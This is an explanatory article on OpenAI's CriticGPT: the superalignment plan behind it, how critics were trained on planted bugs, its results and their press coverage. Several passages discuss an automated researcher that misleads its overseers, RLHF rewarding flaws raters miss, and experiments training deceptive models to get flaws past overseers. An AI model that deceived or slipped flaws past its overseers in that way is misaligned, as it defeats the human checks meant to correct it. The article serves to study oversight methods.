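# The reception of Nat McAleese's CriticGPT and its place in OpenAI's superalignment programme

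## 2018 to May 2024: the superalignment plan and the team that made CriticGPT

CriticGPT is a language model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. OpenAI built it to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, because a rater who first reads a list of possible bugs should miss fewer of them. OpenAI then trains ChatGPT on those ratings. Nat McAleese and colleagues published the work on 27 June 2024. It came out of OpenAI's superalignment programme, begun a year earlier to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI had dissolved the team that ran the programme. Before that team existed, researchers had already proposed having one AI criticise another to help a human judge, as a way to fix a weakness in how companies train chatbots.

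### What human ratings can and cannot teach

A chatbot starts out as a model that predicts the next word of a text. Companies train it to answer questions well using reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes several answers to one request, and a person marks the one they prefer. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, on many of these choices until it can predict how people would score an answer nobody has rated. The chatbot model, which researchers call the policy during training, then writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

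Jan Leike worked on this method at DeepMind, partly with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, before he joined OpenAI in early 2021 and became its head of alignment. The results surprised him. In a 2023 interview for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he told Rob Wiblin that people preferred a small model with RLHF to the raw GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger. For GPT-3, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used in the original training.

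Leike nevertheless thought that RLHF would fail for more capable systems, because it depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and models improve from year to year while raters stay about as good as they were. Training penalises a flaw roughly in proportion to how often raters catch it, and rewards a flaw they never catch if it makes the answer more convincing. Leike gave Wiblin the example of code. Developers want a model to learn not to write bugs, but the ratings fit equally well with a rule against writing bugs that humans find. Similarly, raters who believe something false will reward the model for repeating it, and raters who don't know any biology cannot reliably reward true statements about it.

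These remedies are called scalable oversight. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Leike defined it as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult work. One technique is debate, in which two AIs argue over a question before a human judge. Another, recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues in 2018, leads most directly to CriticGPT.

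Recursive reward modelling works in rounds. Developers first use ordinary RLHF to train a model on a task that people can judge unaided. That model then serves as an assistant, helping people rate a second model on a harder task. Once the second model is good enough, it can help them rate a third on a still harder task, and so on. The premise is that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it. If so, the assistant always has a simpler job than the model under review, and people can check the assistant where they could not check the work itself.

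The simplest assistant Leike described to Filan was a critique model. One model writes code, a separate model reads it and points to a bug, and the human only has to confirm that the bug is there. Leike gave this example almost a year before CriticGPT appeared, and OpenAI had already tried the idea on an easier kind of text.

### The 2022 experiment with summaries

In June 2022 William Saunders, Catherine Yeh, Jeffrey Wu and Leike reported training language models to criticise summaries. Each summary answered a question about a short story, a Wikipedia article or some other text from the internet. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes an experiment in which one group of evaluators saw eight model-written critiques with each summary and a control group saw none. Some summaries came from models, some from people, and some from people whom the researchers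 had asked to plant an important but subtle flaw.

On the model-written summaries, evaluators with critiques found 50% more flaws than the control group. On the deliberately misleading ones, having eight critiques raised the share of evaluators who spotted the planted flaw from 27% to 45%, so more than half still missed it.

This could work even if some critiques were wrong. Leike told Wiblin that evaluators could throw out the bad ones, and that critiques were useful if they occasionally included something the reader would have missed. That holds for a short summary, where a false complaint takes the reader only a moment to check, but it is less obviously true of a long program.

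People rated the self-critiques of larger models as more useful, and scale improved critique-writing more than it improved the summaries. Large models, unlike small ones, could also use their own critiques to write better summaries. These were the encouraging findings for anyone hoping that oversight would keep up with capability.

The researchers also compared how well a model could tell a flawed answer from a sound one with how well it could explain the flaw in words. Leike later called the difference the discriminator-critique gap. To measure it, researchers take an answer, make a second version with a known flaw, and train a model, whose accuracy is D, to pick the worse of the two. They then ask a model built on the same base to critique the flawed version, and C is the share of critiques that mention the flaw. If D is well above C, the model has information about errors that its critiques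 leave out. In the 2022 experiment, the models were better at telling the answers apart than at criticising them, and the gap did not appear to shrink as the models grew.

Leike thought the comparison was a fair test because training a discriminator can draw on every part of the network. He gave Filan a deliberately unrealistic example in which a single neuron showed whether code was bad. Finding that neuron would take roughly as many labelled examples as the logarithm of the number of neurons. With a million neurons, that is about twenty examples if each one rules out half the candidates.

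OpenAI also conceded that summaries were the wrong test in one respect, because a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate one. AI assistance is meant to help with work that people cannot judge well by themselves, which the experiment did not include. Code was a natural next step because programmers routinely miss bugs, and a researcher can plant a bug and know for certain that it is there.

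### The July 2023 plan

OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who was a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist. The company aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work. OpenAI conceded in the announcement that nobody yet knew how to steer or control such a system.

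The team planned to align one AI system of roughly human ability at alignment research, then run a great many copies of it to work out how to align the next, more capable generation. Leike told Wiblin that he expected other people to build an AI that was good at machine-learning research anyway, so the team's job was to make such a system trustworthy enough to use. This plan explains the size of the compute pledge. The team had about 20 people and Leike doubted that it would ever pass a hundred, but with enough chips it could run what he called millions of virtual employees.

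The plan relied on scalable oversight to check the work of these automated researchers. One might produce a paper with a hidden error, or code with a deliberate back door, and human reviewers would probably miss both. AI assistants would help people judge such work, so that the ratings used in training stayed accurate. The programme also included research on generalisation, to find out whether a model trained on easy, checkable problems would behave as intended on hard ones. Interpretability research, which examines a network's internal workings, would provide an independent check after training. The team also planned to train deceptive models on purpose, in harmless settings, to test whether its methods would catch them.

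Leike wanted to try every oversight technique and measure which worked best. In the test he had in mind, a person or a model inserts a subtle bug into a piece of code, reviewers see either the original or the altered version, and researchers count how often they find the bug with and without AI help. He preferred this to comparing assisted amateurs with experts. Experts are sometimes wrong, and in a preliminary trial at OpenAI, people who could not program "didn't even know how to ask the right questions" of the assistant meant to help them find problems in code.

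Nat McAleese was a researcher on the team and helped recruit for it on Twitter when OpenAI announced it. McAleese's Twitter profile described the job as "superalignment by models helping models help models help humans", a brief description of recursive reward modelling.

That line also shows where the plan was most vulnerable. If each model helps to align the next, an error in the first can pass to all the later ones, and at every step the overseer is less capable than the system it oversees. Wiblin put two versions of this worry to Leike. The first automated researcher might be misaligned and mislead its users from the start, or the chain might begin well and go wrong later, in either case without anyone noticing.

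Leike did not dispute that either could happen. He called telling a deceptive system from an aligned one a central problem and the reason the team existed. But he argued that people only had to align the next generation of systems, rather than a vastly superhuman one directly. If that generation was as capable as people, it could help align the one after. Researchers would stay closely involved at each step and publish results for outsiders to criticise. They would also check each system with methods they had kept out of its training, since a model can learn to pass any test it trains on.

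Filan raised a problem that smaller steps would not obviously fix. Human ratings might teach a critic to write criticisms that merely sound good. People who rely on that critic would then get better at spotting what sounds wrong to them, which would repeat the original weakness of RLHF. Leike agreed that this was "one of the key things we need to figure out" and proposed to measure it, for instance by training a deceptive model and seeing how much effort it took to get the model past the overseers. He put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually succeed at 85%, up from about 60% a year before. On a play-money prediction market, the four-year goal had about a 15% chance.

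Leike's reply to both objections is essentially that the chain is safe if people can measure at each link how well the last step went. He said he worried more about knowing how aligned a system was than about making it more aligned. An experiment with planted bugs provides that kind of measurement, at least for the bugs that people know how to plant.

### May 2024

The team lasted less than a year. On 14 May 2024 OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving, and Leike resigned the same week. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a retrospective on the company, puts Leike's resignation within hours of that announcement, while Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a report for Fortune, dates it to Friday 17 May. Leike gave his reasons on X that Friday, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against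 the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research, as Goldman (2024) noted in Fortune. The company moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. According to Kahn, their account of the company's approach emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future ones safe. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival that Amodei had co-founded.

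On 21 May Kahn reported that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the promised computing power. Half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work said it had to rely on the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman and the staff forced his return. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its share of computing power. One source said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

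The pledge had been vague from the start. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether 20% meant a fifth of the chips every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the end. Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that it meant 20% of everything OpenAI then had or had on order, and that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". If so, other groups might have used part of the total for alignment, and the team's own allocation does not quite settle whether OpenAI kept its word. But Leike also said then that he expected to get more compute if he had a good plan for using it, which is hard to reconcile with the refusals Kahn describes.

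A later figure is consistent with this. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated Altman's leadership for the New Yorker in April 2026, and Semafor covered their investigation in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to Tech Brew, they reported that the team received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware.

The team finished some research despite the shortage. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, though one of Kahn's sources said the lack of chips had delayed its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI published the work on critics for code six weeks after disbanding the team.

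## June 2024: what the CriticGPT paper built and measured

CriticGPT reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, then writes a critique that quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with each. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, chose to work on code partly because the automated alignment researcher in OpenAI's plan would spend much of its time programming. It is also easier to confirm that a reported bug is real than that, say, a piece of advice is bad. The researchers took nearly all their material from the requests and answers OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT, and kept answers that were at least half Python code.

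### The "/safedir" bug

The paper's main illustration comes from a security study. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people five programming tasks and let 33 of them use an AI assistant. One task was to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside a folder called "/safedir". Four of the 33 people with the assistant (12%) wrote a secure function, compared with four of the 14 without it (29%). The assistant's code often only checked that the path began with "/safedir".

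ChatGPT made a subtler version of the same mistake. Its function first converts the path to an absolute one, which resolves any "..", the instruction to go up one folder. It then uses Python's startswith() to test whether the path begins with "/safedir". The function correctly refuses a request for "/safedir/../etc/passwd", which becomes "/etc/passwd". But it accepts "/safedir-old/salaries.txt", a file in the wrong folder, because startswith() compares characters without checking where the folder's name ends. Testing for "/safedir/", with a closing slash, would reject that request.

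CriticGPT quoted the faulty line and warned that users could get around it with similarly named folders or with symlinks, which are files that redirect to another location. It recommended a different Python function, commonpath(), which finds the longest folder path that two paths share. For "/safedir-old/salaries.txt" and "/safedir", that shared path is "/", so a check that requires it to be "/safedir" would refuse the file. But commonpath() does not follow symlinks, so a link inside "/safedir" that leads elsewhere would still get through.

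The bug is realistic. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2999* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, traces the same faulty check through three years of releases of a Python package for formatting text. The bug is also well known. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability* documents an automatic scanning rule for the Java version, so finding this bug does not always require a language model.

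The paper's figure shows only the security comment, as does OpenAI's blog post announcing the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). The full critique, in the paper's appendix, has two more complaints. One is that the function opens files only for reading, though the task asked for nothing else. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the model overstated these issues. They also print its critique of an encryption program written by a participant in the security study, and note that at least one comment in that critique reports a bug that does not exist.

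### Training on planted bugs

Most of the training examples began with what the researchers call tampering. A contractor took an answer ChatGPT had written, added a subtle bug to the code, and described the bug as if they had just caught it in a colleague's work. In the paper's example, ChatGPT writes a function that makes a list of n empty lists, and the contractor changes it so that the same empty list appears n times. The output looks identical, but adding an item to one of the lists now adds it to all of them.

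The contractor then ran an existing critic on the altered code three times, and was supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once. If the runs are independent and the critic finds a bug with probability p on each, the rule keeps the bug with probability 1 − p³, which is 87.5% for a bug the critic finds half the time and about 27% for one it finds nine times in ten. The rule therefore mainly removes bugs that the critic almost always finds. The researchers did not enforce it strictly, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They replaced the critic twice during the months of data collection, so contractors wrote many bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

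The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how concise it was. The contractor also gave each critique an overall score relative to the others. Contractors tended to overrate their own critique, though they sometimes judged a model's to be better.

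Planting the bug made these ratings more consistent. A contractor who compares two critiques of untouched code has to check whether each complaint is true, which may involve a software library they have never used, and cannot easily tell what both critiques missed. Two careful people may disagree because one believed a confidently stated false claim and the other preferred the tidier critique. If both know about a planted bug, such as code that repeats one list n times, they can look for a comment about it. In the paper's data, contractors agreed more on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the code was an ordinary poor answer from ChatGPT, but agreed much more when it had a planted bug and they had a description of it.

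Jan Leike, a co-author, gave a related reason in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Researchers may not know how good an original answer was, but they can be fairly sure that the tampered version is worse, so they have a pair of answers with a known ranking. Leike added that it is difficult to make the planted flaws look natural.

The remaining steps followed ordinary RLHF. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, adding as much of ChatGPT's rating data as their computing resources allowed. They then trained the critic to score well on the reward model using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the model changes in each update. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same GPT-4 model, but CriticGPT received less training after that.

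The data set was fairly small. The totals and average lengths in the appendix imply about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones, a smaller share of tampered data than the "large majority" the authors describe. Leaving out the tampered data made critics much worse on both planted bugs and ChatGPT's natural ones. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the less consistent ratings on unmodified code produced a worse reward model. GPT-4 rather than people graded this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

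### Choosing how much to complain

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also something false or trivial. Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT more cautious. On naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's output, this version made fewer spurious claims than ordinary ChatGPT but could also be less comprehensive. The researchers wanted to adjust this balance without training a new model each time, so Maja Trębacz devised a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search.

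It exploits the fixed format of the critiques. Every quoted passage opens with the same marker, so if the program adds that marker to an unfinished critique, the model has to pick another piece of code and comment on it. The search goes as follows:

1. The program adds the marker and has the critic write four alternative continuations.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best two.
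3. The program removes the ending from each of the two, adds the marker again, and has the critic write four continuations of each, making eight new critiques.
4. It repeats the selection and continuation until there have been four rounds in all.

The first round yields four critiques and the other three yield eight each, for a total of 28. From all of these the program picks the one with the highest value of

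rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights

where rm_score is the reward model's score and num_highlights is the number of quoted passages. LENGTH_MODIFIER is a number that the researchers set by hand, and it determines how much reward-model score they will give up for one more highlighted problem.

In an invented example, critique A has a score of 2.0 and two highlights, and critique B has a score of 1.4 and five. With the modifier at 0.1, A gets 2.2 and B gets 1.9, so the program picks A. At 0.3, A gets 2.6 and B gets 2.9, so it picks B. B scores 0.6 lower but has three more highlights, so the choice switches to B when the modifier passes 0.2.

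The researchers tried four search settings, which produced critiques averaging about two, three, four or five highlights. Unless otherwise noted, "CriticGPT" in the paper means the trained model with the setting that averaged about four highlights. The researchers could not say which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because testing this would have required a separate set of human ratings for each one. Running the same search on ordinary ChatGPT made its critiques more comprehensive, but they were still less precise than CriticGPT's.

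### Critics compared with people

Contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT wrote the human critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they declined 4% of tasks. Other contractors then compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and nobody rated their own.

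The researchers ran these tests on two sets of code. One set contained planted bugs that they had kept out of training. The other contained errors ChatGPT had made naturally, taken from cases where an earlier rater had scored the answer low and clearly explained a fault. The natural errors were less severe on average and easier to find, as one would expect of errors a person had already found.

On the planted bugs, contractors preferred the model's critique to the human one more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues report such preferences as Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If critic A has a rating of R_A and critic B a rating of R_B, the estimated probability that a contractor prefers A's critique is

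1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

with a tie counting as half a win for each. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 300 gives 85%. An 80% preference corresponds to a lead of about 241 points.

CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ChatGPT with no special training as a critic. The researchers read the human critiques to find out why. They thought the main reason was that people working alone made fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, and then the difficulty of some of the bugs. They thought some people could surely beat the models, and claimed only that these contractors were typical of those whose ratings trained ChatGPT.

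This comparison is somewhat biased in both directions. Contractors had chosen the bugs because they were hard for a model to find, which should have favoured the people, but CriticGPT had trained on thousands of bugs of the same kind. McAleese and colleagues found that the version without search had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and its advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on natural errors.

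The researchers also estimated how much the training helped. They trained critics of different sizes, up to GPT-4 itself, and measured how often each missed a planted bug. Larger models missed fewer. By extending the trend for ordinary ChatGPT beyond the largest model, they estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT run without the search. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it covers only planted bugs.

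McAleese and colleagues also trained discriminators to recognise tampered code. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that a discriminator does not bring out all of a model's knowledge. That conclusion undercuts the discriminator-critique gap, which Leike had considered a fair test, as a measure of how much a critic fails to report.

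### Two different 63% figures

The abstract of the paper and OpenAI's blog post both give a preference of 63% on natural errors, but for different comparisons. In the abstract it is the share of cases in which contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones. In the post, it is the share in which they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. The appendix of the paper has figures for both:

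| Comparison on ChatGPT's natural errors | Preference for the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

Both statements are correct, and the two numbers happen to round to the same figure. The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide as these but would still exclude 50%, the result if contractors had no preference.

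The post's opening claim that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time" comes from the middle row. It means that another contractor preferred the assisted person's critique in about 60% of comparisons. The figure does not measure what share of bugs assisted people found, or how many more they found than people working alone.

### What people added to the critic

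In the assisted condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in and could edit it. They commonly kept or deleted its comments, and less often reworded them or added their own.

Contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people alone, but not more comprehensive ones than CriticGPT alone. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, so the people mostly helped by filtering these out. On natural errors, assisted contractors also made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone at the same level of comprehensiveness, whatever the search setting.

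Critiques written with CriticGPT's help still contained more invented bugs and nitpicks than those people wrote alone. Contractors evidently accepted some of the model's mistakes, even when they had the code in front of them and could run it.

### "Flawless" answers and competition problems

The researchers also tried the version without search on a large part of ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the contractor decided that the problem was real and serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

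The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, whereas the 6% comes from a check without that selection, so the percentages do not show that the critic made people four times as good at finding errors. If the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, for example, 24% of those would be 6% of the whole set. There was also no known bug to check against, so some contractors may have lowered a rating because a false criticism persuaded them. The test supports the claim that a critic trained on code can pick out other kinds of answer that deserve a second look. Ranking the critiques by reward-model score put more real problems and fewer hallucinations among the top ones.

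The researchers also directly tested whether critics helped people choose the better answer. They collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to hard competition programming problems, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that worked and could not run the code. Giving them critiques of both solutions did not significantly help.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison put the critic at a disadvantage. They had to sample ChatGPT many times to get solutions to problems this hard, while the critic had only one try at each and could not spot the bugs that remained. They also used an early critic without the search, so the finished CriticGPT might have done better. But RLHF relies on choosing between two answers, and the paper's positive results mostly measure the quality of critiques.

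## June and July 2024: how researchers and the press received it

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT on 27 June 2024, it called the model "a step towards being able to evaluate outputs from advanced AI systems" that people find hard to rate without better tools. OpenAI was starting to build similar models into its process for rating ChatGPT's answers and planned to scale the work up. It also conceded that even an expert with a critic may misjudge some extremely complex answers.

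McAleese and colleagues went further in the paper itself, writing that language models had "already passed the point at which typical humans can consistently evaluate their output" unaided. They cited the models' performance on PhD-level science questions as evidence. They also claimed that CriticGPT was the first scalable oversight method shown to help people assess answers to real requests for code. Earlier experiments had mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories that the judges had not read.

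Nat McAleese discussed the work with Wired and IEEE Spectrum. McAleese suggested that people might one day use help from tools like CriticGPT to train an AI more capable than they are, but said the method was not yet strong enough to deal with bias or contested subjects.

That limit comes from training on planted bugs. Contractors can't plant a flaw as cleanly in a summary of a political dispute, because they may disagree about whether the edit made the summary worse.

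### What outside researchers thought

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT professor who works on AI alignment, told Will Knight of Wired that the tool "might lead to big jumps in individual capabilities" and might be a step toward more effective feedback in the long run. MIT News excerpted the interview. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, told IEEE Spectrum that the work was useful but not conceptually new. He worried that the human part of the process could become perfunctory and that subtle biases in the AI could enter the ratings.

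Casper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already published *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in 2023. McAleese and colleagues cite it in their opening paragraphs for the claim that people will be unable to evaluate more capable models reliably.

The paper largely supports Casper on novelty. It calls its core idea simple and attributes it to OpenAI's 2022 work on summaries. It lists the differences as the use of RLHF, larger models and a harder, more realistic test. OpenAI's claim to be first is about evidence, so it is compatible with Casper's view that the idea was old.

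In *AI #71*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz called the work "neat and helpful" and expected it to make ratings more accurate on average. Mowshowitz was more worried about what success would lead to. Mowshowitz considered code "easy mode", because whether a program works is fairly objective, and feared that good results there could hide the dangers of using the method elsewhere. Developers would also be tempted to rely on AI evaluations of AI and to repeat the process many times, which could build "systematic correlated error" into the models and amplify it.

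An invented example shows why correlated errors are worse than scattered ones. Suppose people working alone misjudge 20% of answers at random. Across the thousands of ratings used to train the reward model, the verdict is still right four times out of five on every kind of answer. Now suppose a critic helps them cut the error rate to 10%, but all the remaining mistakes concern one encryption library, used in a tenth of the answers, because the critic wrongly calls it unsafe and the raters believe this. Although the ratings contain half as many errors, the reward model learns to mark down good code that uses the library, and ChatGPT learns to avoid it.

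Mowshowitz connected this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In his view, human spot checks would look good as long as people could understand what was happening, but developers might already depend on the system by the time the results began to diverge.

McAleese and colleagues raise a similar possibility in their discussion of limitations. Critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and a consistent bias in the ratings could make RLHF less effective. An ideal test would train one model on critic-assisted ratings and another on ordinary ones, then compare the code the two models write. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. Without that comparison, the paper does not rule out the outcome Casper and Mowshowitz feared.

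### Would people approve whatever the critic wrote?

The paper does have evidence on Casper's other concern, that people would stop doing the checking themselves. Contractors often deleted some of CriticGPT's comments, so they were doing more than approving what they saw. OpenAI also required the contractors who compared critiques to explain their ratings in writing, and a more experienced reviewer checked a random sample of their work, 14% of tasks for the median contractor.

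These conditions were favourable because contractors typically spent about 50 minutes writing a critique and could run the code. Someone rating a long queue of ordinary ChatGPT answers would probably have less time for each and more reason to trust a comment that sounded right. McAleese and colleagues point out that few long-term studies have examined how such assistance affects contractors' productivity and the final model's quality, so it is hard to know whether people stay careful after months of working with a critic that is usually right.

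The same data are less reassuring about bugs the critic misses, because contractors mostly removed false alarms and added little that the critic had left out. If a critic regularly overlooks one kind of error, people who start from its comments will probably overlook many of those errors too.

CriticGPT had at least one gap of this kind. The version without search had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. This is a small example of the subtle bias Casper described, and the contractors had introduced it unintentionally through their choice of bugs to plant. The search procedure should reduce the problem because it makes critiques more comprehensive.

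Assisted people may also miss some bugs they would have found by themselves, because they spend their time checking the critic's list. Their critiques were more comprehensive on average than those of unassisted people, but they may still have missed more bugs of particular kinds.

### Can a model that hallucinates check another?

A simpler objection is that a model which invents facts is a poor choice to check another, especially when both started from the same GPT-4 model. The German technology site heise online noted in *CriticGPT* that the new model had not solved the problem of hallucination.

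Other research on models that correct their own work gives this objection some support. According to McAleese and colleagues, self-correction has succeeded more clearly when the model receives outside information, such as the result of running a program, than when it only rereads its answer. CriticGPT was meant to work differently, because its comments go to a person who decides whether they are true. That person can supply outside information by looking up a function in the manual or running the code.

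Leike had made a similar argument about the 2022 critiques of summaries, which readers could discard when they were wrong. This worked only partly with CriticGPT, because contractors removed many of the invented bugs but accepted others.

The experiments could not show how many blind spots ChatGPT and CriticGPT share. A person had planted or noticed every bug in the two main test sets, so neither set could include an error that people and both models all miss. The test on "flawless" answers uncovered mistakes that an earlier rater had missed, but only where the critic flagged a problem. This limitation matters most for the future systems OpenAI had in mind, whose errors people would often miss on their own.

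In the July talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, called the comparison between CriticGPT and ChatGPT "somewhat unfair", because OpenAI had given its contractors specific instructions about what a critique should look like and ChatGPT did not follow them exactly. Some of CriticGPT's lead in the preference ratings may therefore be due to the format of its critiques.

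For Leike, "the real test" was whether people choose the right answer more often with a critic's help. The paper's one attempt to measure this was an experiment with competition programming problems. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and hoped that a stronger model would give a clearer one.

Leike also had a partial answer to Mowshowitz's point about spot checks. In the talk he agreed that expert checks would eventually stop working, because there would be no better-qualified people to hire. He proposed instead, much as he had to Filan a year earlier, to train models to get flaws past the overseers and to count how many went unnoticed. The researchers would know about each flaw even if no expert could have found it.

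Such a test would show whether a critic and its users miss the same kinds of flaws, among those a model can plant. It would be less useful for detecting the other kind of bias, in which a critic keeps condemning something harmless, because it counts missed flaws, not false alarms.

### Where the coverage went wrong

Much of the press coverage relied on OpenAI's blog post, and some outlets mistook its 60% preference rate for a 60% improvement in performance. heise online reported that people who use both CriticGPT and ChatGPT for coding perform 60% better than people who use only ChatGPT. TechBriefly's *What is CriticGPT, and what does it do?* (2024) correctly described the task as reviewing code, but also reported 60% better performance.

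A preference rate of 60% is only modestly above the 50% expected by chance, and it doesn't measure how large the improvement was in each case. If CriticGPT always helped people add one small but useful comment, contractors might prefer the assisted critique nearly every time, even though the reviews were only slightly better. If it helped people find a disastrous bug in one review out of ten and made no difference to the rest, the preference rate would be only about 55%, counting ties as half, but most developers would value that critic more.

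heise online also wrote that AI feedback would now take the place of human feedback in ChatGPT's training, before adding that people would still have to confirm the errors. Under OpenAI's plan, people would go on giving the ratings.

The Tom's Guide headline, *AI is better at fixing itself than with human help*, contradicts its own article, which correctly reports the 60% figure and describes a tool for assisting human trainers. CriticGPT also does not fix code, though its comments can suggest a fix. The article attributes to OpenAI the claim that users can now be more confident in ChatGPT's code. OpenAI made no such claim in its post, and it was only beginning to bring critics into its training process.

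The headline does touch on a real weakness in the results, however. Compared with an unassisted person's critique, CriticGPT's did slightly better alone (63%) than with a person's help (60%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that adding a person improved the critiques overall. Mowshowitz's claim that a combined team "does better still" was true of false positives but not of this overall comparison.

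SiliconANGLE (2024) misreported the 24% result, saying that CriticGPT had found errors in 24% of the data that human raters had marked as flawless. The figure covers only the answers that the critic had flagged. SiliconANGLE also described the problems as bugs, though most of the answers were not code.

The Decoder's short news report, *CriticGPT*, avoided these mistakes. It gave the 60% as a share of cases and explained that a person working with the model produced fewer invented errors than the model alone. It also reported the main limitations, including the short code samples and the risk that attackers could use a good bug-finder to look for vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues had raised this risk themselves, but did not think CriticGPT was good enough at finding bugs to change the balance in computer security.

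### What the timing shows about OpenAI

Some coverage treated the paper as news about the company. Harmon (2024), in *OpenAI unveils CriticGPT to combat coding errors in ChatGPT*, a note for the market research firm EMARKETER, described the release in the context of a "few rocky months" for OpenAI that included copyright lawsuits. Wired and IEEE Spectrum both interpreted it in light of the superalignment team's dissolution six weeks earlier. In that context, publishing the paper could suggest that OpenAI was still serious about alignment after the people in charge of it had left.

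IEEE Spectrum described CriticGPT as OpenAI's first alignment research since the team broke up. That overlooks *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, which OpenAI had published on 6 June. It described a method for finding millions of patterns inside GPT-4 that correspond to recognisable concepts. Interpretability research of that kind had been part of the superalignment plan from the start. Sutskever and Leike co-wrote the work, though both had left OpenAI by the time it was published.

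The CriticGPT paper was also largely the work of the old superalignment team. A footnote on the first page calls it joint work of "the superalignment scalable oversight team", and another says that Leike contributed while at OpenAI. The list of contributions credits Leike with managing the superalignment team and with the decision to use code and planted bugs. The authors also thank Leike and Sutskever "for their vision of superalignment".

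The dates in the paper fit this account. Data collection took several months and went through many versions of the models, so it must have started well before the departures in mid-May. The paper lists 8 April as the access date for two online references, which suggests that the authors were already preparing the manuscript by then. It lists 12 June for a third, almost four weeks after OpenAI dissolved the team and 15 days before publication.

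That third reference is OpenAI's 2022 description of its approach to alignment. The authors cite it for the statement that the company's "mainline plan" is to build an AI research assistant and have it do large amounts of alignment research. Leike's team had existed to carry out this plan. The researchers still described it as OpenAI's plan in the June paper, but they may have written that sentence months earlier, and it does not show that the company's leaders had decided to keep funding the plan.

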